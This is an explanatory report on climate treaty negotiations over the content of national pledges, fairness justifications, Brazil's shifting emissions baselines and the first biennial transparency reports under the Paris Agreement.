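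Parties also disagreed about the structured summary, the part of the report where a Party compares its chosen indicators with their starting values and targets. UNFCCC's *Common tabular formats for the electronic reporting of the information*, a co-facilitators' note from June 2021, records that some Parties wanted to be free to use text or graphics. Others replied that the Katowice rules require so many numbers that the summary has to be a table. Parties did agree that the formats had to suit every type of NDC, with room for descriptions as well as figures. That made common tables easier to accept, because a country with a descriptive pledge could put words in the cells instead of inventing a number.

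### From Baku to Antalya

Parties returned to the question of features at Baku in November 2024. By then they had more experience of writing NDCs, as well as the results of the first global stocktake. C2ES had suggested modest guidance for the meeting, such as encouraging absolute targets, separating emissions cuts from removals by forests and other sinks, and clarifying which parts of a pledge depend on outside support. Only 44 per cent of NDCs at the time had economy-wide targets covering all greenhouse gases. But the Parties postponed the matter again, to 2026.

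States held four rounds of informal consultations on the features of national pledges in Antalya, Türkiye, last month. *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026), another bulletin from Third World Network, describes heated exchanges.

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and several other developed countries wanted future NDCs to be quantifiable and comparable, with no distinction between developed and developing countries. So did the Alliance of Small Island States and the Least Developed Countries, which makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between rich and poor. They argued that if warming exceeds 1.5°C, emissions will have to follow a path that lets temperatures peak and then fall, and that nobody can assess each country's contribution to this unless pledges are quantifiable and comparable.

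China, again speaking for the LMDC, replied that the treaty already provides guidance on NDCs and that "it is up to Parties to determine the content". It said the talks should only compile the features already in the treaty, and called comparing NDCs "intrusive". Zimbabwe, for the African Group, said Parties needed no new features because they were using the list of required information and had become more transparent. Saudi Arabia, for the Arab Group, also considered the existing guidance sufficient. These groups, along with Egypt and India, stressed that NDCs also concern adaptation, finance and technology. The African Group considered the features about support the most important.

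Some of these arguments are persuasive. Egypt observed that a Party could propose the most complicated features and "still have no ambition". The imaginary government's pledge is an example, because it is numerical and covers the whole economy but lets emissions rise. Egypt also said that nobody has defined a pledge "aligned" with 1.5°C, and that defining one would first require working out each country's fair share of the effort from its historical responsibility. Parties have never agreed on how to do that.

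Other arguments were weaker. Egypt said the Katowice decision had confirmed that no further guidance was necessary, but that decision put further guidance on the agenda for 2024. China said the purpose of NDCs is not aggregation, but Parties have to assess their collective progress in the global stocktake, and they can hardly do that without adding up the pledges.

Some Parties also wanted to cite the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion. China answered that the opinion went far beyond the Paris Agreement, and Egypt said it did not create a need for new features.

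The two camps also disagreed on whether and when to continue the discussion. The co-facilitators proposed continuing at the next annual session, in 2027. Many developing countries wanted to close the item for good, while developed countries wanted to resume as early as June 2027. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that there was no consensus by the end of the conference, so draft Rule 16 applied. Under this rule of procedure, an unfinished item goes automatically onto the next session's agenda unless the Parties decide otherwise, so the opponents of new features could block them but could not remove the item on their own.

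The conference's main political text, the "Antalya pact", also failed. Chatterjee and Kung largely blame the European Union. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. This failure probably did not determine the outcome of the features item, because talks on that item had already stalled by 19 November, three days before the conference closed.

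### What the 2027 review can reopen

Parties are due to start reviewing the required information in 2027, when features will also be back on the agenda, and to finish the review with a decision in 2028. C2ES warned in 2024 that the two subjects could overlap and said Parties should avoid duplicating work.

In the review, Parties can add, delete or reword any of the thirty items in Annex I. They could adopt the more specific questions about the stocktake that the German researchers proposed, or require each country to say which items it thinks do not apply to it. They could also revive old demands, such as India's demand for information on planned finance or the proposal for a common format. If they reach no agreement, the present list stays in force, so a deadlock would do less harm than the deadlock over features has done.

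The review concerns information, so it is not the place to require that every pledge be quantified. But Parties could come close by adding an item that obliges each country to state, in tonnes, the emissions it expects in the target year if it keeps its pledge. The imaginary government could then keep its target per unit of output, but it would have to publish the figure of 896 million tonnes. This would give the EU and the small islands much of the comparability they want. The LMDC would probably recognise the item as an attempt to influence the pledges themselves. At Antalya, China was already warning against "teaching Parties how to formulate their NDCs".

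### Why the line fell where it did

The reason is partly legal. The Paris Agreement lets the CMA make binding rules on information and accounting, but no article gives it similar authority over features in general, so it could probably do little more than recommend them.

Parties have agreed to recommend certain features, without calling them that. They have encouraged one another to submit NDCs in 2025 that end in 2035, and to adopt economy-wide targets that cover all gases and align with 1.5°C, "in the light of different national circumstances". Governments accepted these recommendations in texts that leave each country free to do something else, but many of the same governments objected at Antalya when the talks turned to standards for every NDC.

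States agreed on required information mainly because it doesn't limit which pledges they can make, as required features would. A government can meet any demand for information with the pledge it was going to make anyway, though this takes some paperwork and perhaps causes some embarrassment. But a rule that targets must be absolute would rule out a target for emissions per unit of output, and a rule that they must cover the whole economy would stop a country from leaving out its farms. Governments that rely on such options, or might want them later, have good reason to refuse these rules, and a few governments can block them because the Parties decide by consensus.

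## Does it help to make countries explain why their pledge is fair?

Parties have never agreed on what makes a climate pledge (NDC) fair, so the Katowice list calls for each party to explain why it thinks its own pledge is fair. Nearly all do. Critics outside the treaty have shown that many explanations are weak, but there is little sign that governments have changed their pledges in response.

### A question without a standard

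Heading 6 of the list has five items. Under the first two, a Party must explain how it considers its NDC fair and ambitious in light of its national circumstances, and set out its fairness considerations, "including reflecting on equity". The other three cover how the Party has addressed the treaty's expectations that each NDC will be stronger than the last and that developed countries will lead, and Article 4.6, which gives the least developed countries and small island states more latitude. The UNFCCC's 2018 decision names no indicator for any of these items, so a government may cite its income, past emissions or population, or nothing measurable.

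An agreed indicator would have come close to a formula for dividing up the work. If Parties had settled on emissions per person, anyone could have combined it with the temperature goal to calculate roughly what each country's pledge should be. Countries would then have had little freedom to set their own pledges.

In *National 'fair shares' in reducing greenhouse gas emissions*, Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) trace how successive treaty texts have added criteria without ranking them. The Rio Declaration of 1992 linked countries' responsibilities to their contributions to environmental damage. The climate convention of the same year added their capabilities, and the Paris Agreement added their "different national circumstances". Under a rule based on past emissions, countries that industrialised early would have to do the most, while a rule based on income would also require a lot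 from countries that became rich recently. Rajamani and colleagues write that the Paris Agreement "deliberately sidesteps" the issue.

### The first answers

A conference in Lima had already invited countries in 2014 to explain why their pledges were fair, so the first round contains many such explanations. Winkler, Höhne and colleagues (2017), in *Countries start to explain how their climate contributions are fair*, read the 163 pledges that Parties had submitted by October 2016. They recorded which indicators each government used and rated how well the government supported its claim to fairness.

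Seventy-five pledges, or 46 per cent, gave no detailed support. Another 86 contained some analysis by the country's own experts, and only two, from Nigeria and South Africa, drew on work by experts elsewhere. Forty-seven countries named an indicator without giving its value, 29 gave a value, and only nine also said what the indicator implied for their emissions or policies. No government worked out what would happen if every other country used its chosen indicator in the same way. The World Resources Institute (WRI) also found that many countries made statements about fairness with no supporting information.

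Governments tended to choose indicators that made them look good. China referred only to its emissions per unit of economic output, on which it ranked better than on emissions per person. Only 16 per cent of countries with above-average emissions per person used the per-person indicator, compared with 54 per cent of countries below the average. Most of those above-average countries that used it pointed to a falling trend instead of the level.

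But some governments missed their best argument. Mali gave a figure only for its small share of world emissions, although it had the lowest emissions and income per person of the twelve countries that Winkler and colleagues compared in detail. Some weak statements may therefore reflect a lack of time or expertise more than deliberate strategy.

### The "small share" argument

The most common argument about cutting emissions, made in 101 of the 163 pledges, was that the country produces only a small share of the world total. Of the countries that made it, 96 had shares below 1 per cent and 86 had shares below 0.3 per cent, so the statement was usually true.

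Together, however, the 101 countries produced 23.5 per cent of world emissions in 2012 (Winkler and colleagues round this to 24), an average of 0.23 per cent each. Each government can say that its own cuts would barely affect the climate. But suppose that they all therefore make no cuts, and that the world has to reduce emissions by 60 per cent, roughly what a 1.5°C path requires by 2035. If the shares have not changed since 2012, the other countries, which produce the remaining 76.5 per cent, would have to cut their emissions by 78 per cent (60 ÷ 76.5).

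Many other countries could make the same argument. With nearly 200 Parties, the average share is about half of one per cent, so "less than 1 per cent" describes an ordinary country. A large emitter could also make the argument for each of its provinces, since 30 per cent of world emissions could be split among 100 provinces with 0.3 per cent each. If every small share were excused, almost everybody could be excused, and world emissions would not fall.

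A country's share also depends heavily on the size of its population. Imagine two countries that each emit 106 million tonnes a year, about 0.2 per cent of the world total. If one has 5 million people and the other has 100 million, the first emits 21 tonnes per person and the second about one. The more populous country has a good case for doing less, but that case rests on its low emissions per person, not on its share of the world total.

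Several courts have rejected the argument. Rajamani and colleagues cite the Dutch Supreme Court, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and, in a case about a mining project, the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. The Australian judge reasoned that climate change has many sources, each small beside the global total, and that the solution is to cut emissions from those sources. Canada's Supreme Court later quoted the passage with approval.

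### Have the explanations improved?

Rajamani and colleagues updated the earlier dataset to the end of 2020, when it covered 168 NDCs:

| Argument for fairness | Pledges to October 2016 (163) | Pledges to December 2020 (168) |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of world emissions | 101 | 111 |
| Emissions per person | 60 | 73 |
| Status as a least developed country or small island state | 55 | 61 |
| Historical responsibility | 21 | 37 |

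The small-share argument became slightly more common, and 52 of the 111 countries that used it in 2020 were neither least developed countries nor small island states. More governments referred to historical responsibility, which is easier to defend. But only 41 of the 168 documents were revised pledges. Most of the others were carried over from the first round, so the figures are weak evidence of what governments had learned.

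The UN secretariat's syntheses cover more of the revised pledges. UNFCCC's 2021 synthesis found that more than 90 per cent of Parties explained why their NDC was fair and ambitious. In the 2024 synthesis the figure was 98 per cent, and 56 per cent of Parties based their case for fairness on their share of world emissions, their emissions per person, or trends in such measures. The secretariat did not report how many gave numbers. It did report that some Parties tried to show that their NDCs were ambitious by providing more information for clarity, transparency and understanding, so they were treating their answers to the rest of the list as evidence of ambition.

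There is even less evidence for the 2025 round, since UNFCCC's summary of the new pledges gives a figure for the required information as a whole but none for the fairness statements. *From principles to practice* (2026) returns to the first NDCs and finds that most countries chose fairness principles that suited them and avoided those that would justify stronger cuts. Poorer countries with low historical emissions relied most on principles that international environmental law recognises, while developed countries generally did not use them. Nearly every country now explains why its pledge is fair, but nobody has shown that the explanations are better than they were in 2015.

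### Giving reasons, like a judge

Rajamani and Bodansky compare countries that must explain their pledges to judges, who must give reasons that others can attack. The comparison suggests that the duty to explain is useful even when the explanation is poor. Their example in *The Paris Rulebook* is the argument that a pledge is fair because the country's share of world emissions is small. A government that announces only a 30 per cent cut gives critics little to refute. If it adds that the cut is fair because the country emits only 0.2 per cent of the world total, critics can reply that the countries making this argument together produce almost a quarter of that total.

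But judges reason from statutes and precedents that other people wrote, whereas a government explaining its NDC can pick its own benchmark. By 2020, 55 NDCs cited improvement on the country's own earlier effort, and 26 argued that the pledge was fair because it was in line with the country's own targets, which is close to circular. The imaginary government from earlier sections does something similar when it points out that its target is 25 per cent below its own economists' forecast.

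This objection is serious, but it does not apply to every explanation. Some reasons, such as the small-share argument, fail if every country uses them, and a critic can show this without an agreed benchmark. Low emissions per person is a better reason, because every country below the average could use it without excusing any country above it. The duty to explain can therefore expose arguments that do not generalise, but it cannot settle a dispute between two that do, such as one government's appeal to historical responsibility and another's appeal to present income.

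Rajamani and colleagues tried to supply the missing law by testing each justification against the principles of international environmental law. They accept emissions per person, income per person, historical responsibility and the special position of the least developed countries and small islands. They reject the small-share argument for all other countries, along with arguments based on least-cost pathways and emissions per unit of output. Their test still leaves a wide range of fair shares for each country, and they acknowledge that some of the principles are not binding. After narrowing the range to fit the temperature goal, they conclude that developed countries would need to cut their emissions below zero by 2030, a benchmark that few governments will volunteer for because they are certain to miss it.

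### Who does the criticising

The experts who review Parties' reports are not allowed to judge whether a pledge is adequate, so outsiders do this instead. The best-known is Climate Action Tracker, an independent project. It rates each country's 2030 target by comparing it with a range of fair shares based on responsibility, capability and equality, and separately with what the country would do on the cheapest global path to 1.5°C. The ratings also show how much the world would warm if every country followed the same approach, a calculation that governments left out of their first pledges.

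The tracker's analysts lowered their rating of Brazil's 2030 target against its fair share from "Almost sufficient" to "Insufficient", although the target had not changed. "Insufficient" means that warming would exceed 2°C and could reach 3°C if all countries did the same. The downgrade came after Brazil published a climate plan that showed how much each sector would contribute. The analysts welcomed the added transparency, but the plan relies on forests to absorb carbon, which leaves more room for emissions from the rest of the economy.

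Brazil published more and critics used it, which is how Rajamani and Bodansky expect reasons to work. But this also gives other governments a motive to publish less, and the revealing information came from a national plan, not a statement of fairness.

Campaign groups apply their own tests. Climate Action Network's *NDCs 3.0* assesses whether developed countries are ending fossil fuel production, providing public climate finance and ensuring a just transition, and finds that every country fails all three tests. Civil Society Equity Review's *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025), supported by groups including ActionAid International, assesses the new NDCs against fair shares across and within countries. Critics choose their benchmarks, as governments do, and a government can dismiss a test that all its peers have also failed.

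The group of researchers who do the detailed work is also small. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, which helps run Climate Action Tracker, co-wrote the 2017 study of fairness claims, the 2021 study of fair shares and the German study of 20 updated NDCs.

Clear cases of a government strengthening its pledge because of such criticism are hard to find. Brazil weakened its 2030 target in 2020, outside researchers pointed this out, and Brazil restored the original limits in 2023. But it had elected a new president in the meantime, which explains the change at least as well as the criticism does.

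Courts have had more effect. Germany raised its 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent below 1990 levels within months of a 2021 ruling by its constitutional court. But the court was applying the German constitution to a national climate law, and could have reached the same result without heading 6. The judges had a standard that the government had not chosen and the power to enforce it, both of which the treaty lacks.

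### Asking for better reasons

Winkler and colleagues proposed two ways to make the question more specific while leaving governments a choice. In one, each country would pick from a menu of indicators, with guidance on how to calculate them. This would deal with a basic problem in the first round, when countries used such different years, gases and sectors that their "small shares" added up to only 18.2 per cent by their own figures.

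The other is a set of tiers of increasing detail that countries would move up over time. At the lowest tier, a government names its indicator. At the next, it says what the indicator implies for its own emissions. At the highest, it describes what the same principle would require of every country for the world to meet the temperature goal.

The highest tier would do the most good because it requires a government to test its own argument. A country that justified its pledge by its small share of emissions would have to say what would happen if every other small emitter did the same. Parties could add this requirement to heading 6 in the review that begins next year, since they would not need to agree on an indicator first. A treaty on frontier AI could call for a similar explanation of why a national policy is adequate. Governments with weak arguments would probably stay on the lowest tier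 for as long as the rules let them.

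## Can a country change how its pledge is measured after making it?

A government may change the figures behind its climate pledge (NDC) when its data improve, as long as it reports the change. Such a change can weaken the pledge. In December 2020 Brazil kept its target of a 43 per cent emissions cut but revised the underlying figures, which raised the amount it could emit in 2030 by about a third. The Katowice accounting rules did not yet bind Brazil, and they probably would not have prevented the revision if they had.

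### What a Party has to keep the same

The rules are in Annex II to the UNFCCC decision of 2018. Annex I, the list of required information, applies when a Party submits its pledge. Annex II applies when the Party later reports on how it is carrying the pledge out. Besides prescribing the IPCC's methods, it contains five rules that limit or expose changes:

| Subject | Rule for the Party | What it could prevent |
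|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Keep the same coverage, definitions, data sources, metrics, assumptions and methods between pledge and report | Measuring the base year one way and the target year another |
| Technical changes | Revise a baseline or forecast only to reflect a change in the national inventory, or to improve accuracy while keeping methods consistent | Moving a baseline because the target has become inconvenient |
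| Disclosure | Report every change of method and every technical update | Revising figures silently |
| Continued inclusion | Keep counting a source of emissions once the pledge includes it | Dropping a sector whose emissions are rising |
| Exclusions | Explain why the pledge leaves out any category of emissions | Omitting a source without comment |

Consistency matters in the choice of metric because scientists have proposed more than one set of factors for converting other gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent. Talanoa Institute's *Brazilian NDC with corrected targets for 2025 and 2030* (2023), a check of Brazil's pledge by a Brazilian policy institute, gives the country's 2005 emissions as 2.56 billion tonnes on one metric and 2.06 billion on another. If a government used the higher figure for its base year and then switched metrics, its emissions would appear to have fallen by about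 20 per cent even if they had not changed.

The rules are worded less strictly than the table suggests. Parties "shall" account for their NDCs in accordance with Annex II, but under the annex, technical changes only "should" reflect one of the two permitted grounds. Parties need only "strive" to include every category of emissions and to avoid overestimating in their forecasts.

Small breaches also attract little attention. Argentina's first NDC covered sulphur hexafluoride, a gas used in electrical equipment, but its second omitted it. De Villafranca Casas and colleagues counted this as a step backwards, although Argentina still passed their test of comprehensiveness. Brazil's NDC leaves out nitrogen trifluoride, which is used in making electronics. Where the template calls for an explanation, the government wrote in 2020 only that it had kept the gases from its 2015 pledge, which does not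 explain the omission. The omission hardly matters in this case, because the gas makes up less than 0.01 per cent of the global total, according to ISIpedia's *Short introduction on Brazil's emissions*. But a government could use the same sentence to leave out a large source.

### The structured summary

Parties apply these rules in the structured summary, the part of their two-yearly report that tracks the pledge. Each Party chooses an indicator, such as total emissions, emissions per unit of output or the area of forest replanted, and reports its latest value alongside the starting value and the target. A draft of the summary table from the UNFCCC negotiations also has a row for updates to the starting value "in accordance with the GHG inventory, if any".

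Suppose the imaginary government, which promised to cut emissions per unit of output by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2035, submits a report in 2034. Its statisticians have discovered methane leaks from gas pipelines. The leaks amounted to 40 million tonnes in 2020, so the estimate of that year's emissions rises from 800 to 840 million tonnes.

| Entry | Invented value (tonnes per million dollars of output) |
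|---|---|
| Starting value in the NDC, 2020 | 400 |
| Updated starting value, 2020 | 420, because the inventory now includes pipeline leaks |
| Latest value, 2032 | 310 |
| Target, 2035 | 294, which is 30 per cent below 420 |

The country has achieved a cut of 26 per cent and needs 30. But the target has also moved, from the 280 tonnes per million dollars in the government's NDC to 294. With the output that the government expects in 2035, that raises the total emissions implied by the target from 896 million tonnes to 941 million.

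Whether this weakens the pledge depends on whether the leaks continue. If they still amount to 40 million tonnes in 2035, the old limit of 896 million, which ignored them, is equivalent to 936 million under the new method. A limit of 941 million is then nearly the same, and keeping the old number would unintentionally make the pledge stricter. But if engineers stopped the leaks by replacing the pipes in 2025, counting them raises only the base-year total, and the new target lets the country emit an extra 45 million tonnes.

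The government had put both numbers in its NDC, 280 tonnes and 30 per cent, without saying which would prevail if they no longer matched. Brazil's original pledge had the same flaw.

### Four versions of Brazil's pledge

In September 2015, Brazil promised to cut emissions by 37 per cent from the 2005 level by 2025, with an "indicative" cut of 43 per cent by 2030. In an attachment, the government translated the percentages into limits of 1.3 and 1.2 billion tonnes. It has since changed the 2030 target three times:

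| Version | Cut from 2005 level by 2030 | 2005 emissions (billion tonnes) | Limit for 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 43 per cent | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 43 per cent | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 50 per cent | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 53.1 per cent | 2.56 | 1.20, now fixed |

The higher figure for 2005 came from government experts' improved method for estimating emissions from land use, according to *NDC and the carbon trick maneuver* (2020) by Observatório do Clima, a network of Brazilian environmental groups. Brazil sent the new figure to the UN in April 2016, nearly three years before Jair Bolsonaro became president, but did not change the pledge. In December 2020, Bolsonaro's government confirmed the percentages and applied them to the new figure. Keeping the limit at 1.2 billion tonnes would have required a pledge to cut emissions by 57 per cent.

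Observatório do Clima estimated Brazil's net emissions in 2019 at 1.57 billion tonnes, so a limit of 1.6 billion required no cut, while a limit of 1.2 billion would have required a cut of 24 per cent.

The government could say in its defence that the percentages were its target, and that the tonnes came from an attachment its predecessor had provided "for clarification purposes only". Even Observatório do Clima accepts that changes of method are normal and that targets should take account of the latest inventory. But Brazil resembles the imaginary country that has already replaced its pipes. De Villafranca Casas and colleagues point out that its emissions were close to their all-time high in 2005 and much lower from 2009 onwards. A correction that adds 700 million tonnes to a year of heavy deforestation probably adds much less to a year with half as much clearing, so keeping the same percentage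 made the target easier to meet.

In 2022 the same government raised the headline cut to 50 per cent, and a newer inventory lowered the 2005 figure to 2.56 billion tonnes. The limit fell to 1.28 billion tonnes, still above the original limit. The new inventory accounted for over 40 per cent of that fall, because even a 43 per cent cut from the lower figure would have brought the limit down to 1.46 billion. The Brazilian Report, a news outlet, called the update "a dud" and complained that the government kept shifting the baseline.

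The 2023 version, from the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, makes tonnes the target instead of percentages. The targets are 1.32 billion tonnes for 2025 and 1.20 billion for 2030, and the percentages change whenever the inventory does. The cut for 2030 is now 53.1 per cent, ten points higher than in the 2015 version, but Talanoa Institute notes that the increase reflects newer data, not greater effort. A reader who followed only the percentages would have missed the weakening in 2020 and mistaken the 2023 return to the original target for a strengthening.

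### Which entries made the change visible

The Government of Brazil's December 2020 update, *Brazil's Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC)*, follows the Katowice template item by item, although the template was still voluntary for a first NDC. The useful entries are all under the first heading, where the government gave 2005 as the base year, repeated the percentages and named the national inventory as its source. Item 1(b) calls for the indicator's value in the base year, but the government gave no number and referred readers to a document it had sent to the UN in 2016. Analysts at ISIpedia found the figure on page 40, and with it anyone could calculate the limit of 1.6 billion tonnes.

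A reader with only the 2020 update would still not have known that the limit had risen. Critics could work this out only from the figure of 1.2 billion tonnes in the 2015 attachment, which Brazil had published three years before the Katowice list existed. The government was also supposed to explain how the new pledge went beyond the old one. It presented the 43 per cent for 2030 as an increase on the 37 per cent for 2025, without mentioning that the 2015 pledge already contained an indicative 43 per cent.

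Observatório do Clima published its analysis the day after Brazil submitted the update. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* also found that the new base-year data raised the limits for both 2025 and 2030 by more than 400 million tonnes. De Villafranca Casas and colleagues judged that Brazil had provided the required information and that its target had become weaker. So specialists could find the change quickly from the entries, but only because they knew where to look and had an older figure to compare.

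### Why Brazil reversed the change

Six young activists sued the government in April 2021. They called the change "climate pedalling", after a Brazilian expression for budget tricks. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environment and Others*, a federal court in São Paulo accepted that it could hear a claim based on the Paris Agreement. But it refused an injunction because it could not tell from a preliminary examination whether the update fell short of Brazil's highest possible ambition. The government argued that domestic courts had no authority over such acts and that the update followed international best practice. Observatório do Clima brought a second case, in which the government declined to seek a settlement in November 2021, according to the same database.

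Neither case had led to a court order when the government corrected the pledge. Lula took office in January 2023, and in September a committee of 18 ministries decided to restore the 2015 limits, according to AP's *Brazil restores stricter climate goals weakened under former administration* (2023). Política por Inteiro's *Brasil retomará ambição da NDC de 2015, corrigindo pedalada climática* (2023) dates the decision to 14 September. The government settled with the young activists in late November, after it had submitted the corrected pledge. At the signing, environment minister Marina Silva said that Brazil was returning to its original commitment, according to Correio Braziliense (2023).

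This sequence suggests that the election mattered more than the lawsuits, but the critics probably had some influence. In 2022, while both cases were pending, Bolsonaro's own government reversed most of the increase, though the new inventory accounted for part of that reversal. The use of absolute limits in the final correction also came from outside the government. Talanoa Institute and its monitoring project had been proposing them since 2020, according to Política por Inteiro's *Brazil sets absolute emissions targets in revised NDC*.

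The lawsuit also led the government to promise transparency and broad public participation in setting its next target, in a clause quoted by University College Cork's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environmental Affairs*. The government held no public consultation on the corrected pledge, which, according to Talanoa Institute, also included no information about how officials had prepared it.

### Mexico's forecast

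De Villafranca Casas and colleagues found that Mexico also weakened its pledge by keeping its percentages and raising the baseline. Mexico's baseline, however, is a forecast of emissions in 2030 without new climate policies, which is much harder to check than an inventory. Researchers can use fuel records and satellite images from 2005 to judge whether a new estimate for that year is better than the old one, but nobody can observe what Mexico would have emitted in 2030 without its climate policies. A government may raise its baseline because it really expects faster growth, or it may claim to expect faster growth because it wants an easier target.

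Annex II offers little protection here beyond the duty to "strive" to avoid overestimates. The list of required information protects more, because a critic who knows the growth rate behind a baseline can dispute it. Governments could prevent later revisions by freezing the forecast when they submit the pledge, but an unexpected recession could let a country meet its target without any climate policy, and a boom could put the target out of reach.

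### What the rules do not prevent

The accounting rules become compulsory only with a Party's second NDC, so they did not bind any of the four versions of Brazil's first pledge. If they had applied in 2020, the government would have had to disclose the revision in tonnes in its next structured summary. It could still have kept the 43 per cent target, because the rules allow a Party to change its baseline when its inventory changes.

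Brazil's second NDC, submitted in November 2024, will be a better test. The government promises to cut emissions by 59 to 67 per cent from the 2005 level by 2035, which it says would bring them down to between 850 and 1,050 million tonnes. Climate Action Tracker classifies this as a percentage target with indicative absolute levels, so Brazil has gone back to the form of its 2015 pledge. If a future inventory raised the 2005 figure back to 2.8 billion tonnes, the percentages would allow up to 1,148 million tonnes, almost 100 million more than the government's current upper limit. Annex II does not specify which limit would apply.

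A consistency rule also does little if a government has not yet chosen its method. In 2020 Brazil left two of the forestry items open, including its treatment of wildfires and other natural disturbances, and wrote that it would define its approach later. Annex II would require Brazil to describe the approach it chose, but by then officials would know which approach produced the better result.

Parties could reduce these problems when they review the required information in 2027, without interfering with anyone's inventory. They could require a Party whose pledge has both a percentage and an absolute figure to state which one prevails if the data change. They could also require a Party that revises a baseline to publish its previous target recalculated with the new data. Under that requirement, Brazil's 2020 pledge would have had to show its previous target recalculated as 57 per cent, alongside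 the 43 per cent it pledged.

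## What have common reporting tables and the first transparency reports delivered?

Every two years, Parties to the Paris Agreement submit a biennial transparency report on their emissions, progress towards their pledges (NDCs) and support such as climate finance. They enter much of this information in common tables adopted at Glasgow in 2021 (decision 5/CMA.3). The first round has produced emissions figures that readers can add up across countries responsible for most of the world's emissions. It has been much less successful at showing how well countries are keeping their pledges.

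### What the tables contain

Countries report in three sets of tables. The inventory tables list a country's emissions and removals for each year, by gas and by source. The progress tables describe the NDC, set out the policies that support it and include the structured summary of the country's chosen indicators. The support tables cover the money, technology and training that a country provides, needs or receives.

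Each answer has a fixed place in a table, so software can collect it from a hundred countries at once. The UN climate secretariat did this with policies in its synthesis of the first reports, *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (UNFCCC, 2025). Ninety-one Parties listed 4,816 policies, and 82 of those Parties used the standard table. The secretariat found that governments had implemented 75 per cent of the policies, adopted 14 per cent and only planned 11 per cent. It also found that the number of new policies rose sharply in 2018 and peaked in 2021, when most pledges began to run.

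Standard columns help less when Parties can write what they like in them. In the policy table's column for the type of instrument, such as a tax or a regulation, Parties entered more than 700 types or combinations of types.

The inventory tables also have codes for explaining gaps. Besides the flexibility code, one marks a source that a government has not estimated, and another marks emissions it has counted in a different row.

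### Who has reported

Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries' First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026) puts the number of reports that arrived by the deadline at 88, out of 195 Parties. Others followed over the next two years:

| Date | State of the first round |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 (deadline) | 88 reports |
| 15 April 2025 | 101 reports |
| March 2026 | About 132 reports |
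| November 2026 | 140 reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 peer considerations |

The November figures come from a UNFCCC draft of the failed Antalya pact, though the dispute over the pact was not about these numbers.

About 55 Parties had therefore not reported almost two years after the deadline. Some of them did not have to, because least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Twenty-seven such countries had chosen to report by June 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* gives 31 December 2026 as the next deadline, so some countries' second reports will be due before they have submitted their first.

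Not every report came with its tables. By April 2025 the secretariat had received 98 sets of inventory tables, 84 of progress tables and 66 of support tables. The shortage of support tables is partly legitimate, since developing countries do not have to report the support they receive. The missing progress tables are harder to excuse. Reporting on adaptation to climate change is voluntary, yet 91 Parties did it, more than filed the progress tables on their own pledges. But a chapter on adaptation is easier to write than a table of indicators, and it may help a country attract finance.

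### What readers can add up

Of the data Parties reported, emissions figures were the best suited to adding up. The secretariat could total them because Parties had already agreed on a method, a unit and a table. It had figures for 2005, 2020 and 2021 from 81 Parties, which produced about 69 per cent of world emissions in 2021. Excluding forests and other land use, their combined emissions rose 15.6 per cent, from 31.7 billion tonnes in 2005 to 36.6 billion in 2021. The rules normally require figures from 1990 onwards, but developing countries may start later, and relatively few Parties went back that far.

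Reporting on loss and damage, the harm that climate change does to countries, had none of these. Sixty-one Parties provided information, some in more than 20 pages and others in one page or less. According to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), the lack of standard methods and guidelines prevents a standardised synthesis of this information.

Governments reported climate finance in common tables and a common unit, but they had no agreed definition of it. Thirty-seven Parties reported providing or mobilising an average of 63.2 billion dollars a year in 2021 and 2022, and 49 developing countries reported receiving a total of 60.8 billion. Nobody can use these figures to check whether the money arrived, because one is a yearly average and the other is a total, and because governments count different things as climate finance.

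Emissions forecasts fell short because few Parties provided them. Of the 53 that did, 23 were EU countries that the EU's own forecast already covered. That left 30 Parties with about 32 per cent of global emissions. They expect their combined emissions in 2030 to be 8 per cent below the 2020 level under existing policies, and 11.5 per cent below it if they also carry out planned ones. Sixteen of the 30 gave no forecast that included planned policies, so for the second figure the secretariat reused their forecasts for existing policies.

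### Fifty countries closer to their targets

The secretariat found that 50 Parties, with 58.6 per cent of global emissions, had made progress towards their targets. It compared the latest value of each Party's indicator with the starting value and the target, where the type of pledge allowed this. It examined 79 Parties, counting the EU and its members as one, and reached a verdict on 68:

| Type of target | Parties | Progress | Mixed, or more effort needed | Not possible to assess |
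|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut below a forecast | 28 | 19 | 0 | 9 |
| Cut below a base year | 23 | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| Several targets at once | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Fixed level of emissions | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut in emissions intensity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Emissions budget for a period | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other, such as net zero or a set of policies | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

What counted as "progress" depended on the type of target. Parties with a base-year target had to move closer to it, while Parties that had promised a cut below a forecast only had to emit less than the forecast, which usually rises over time. All 19 Parties with forecast-based targets that the secretariat could assess passed, compared with 15 of the 22 with base-year targets. The 19 may have had better policies, but their own governments also produced the forecasts they had to beat.

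The imaginary government from earlier sections, which promised to cut emissions per unit of output, could also pass. Suppose it reports 360 tonnes per million dollars of output, down from 400 in 2020, while output has grown from 2 trillion to 2.4 trillion dollars. The indicator has moved towards the target of 280, which counts as progress, but emissions have risen from 800 million to 864 million tonnes.

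The result is also limited because the data stop at 2022, two years into most pledges, and the pandemic and the recovery from it affected emissions in both years. More recent assessments are more negative. Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026) bases its title on the findings of three reports that the UN climate body published by late October.

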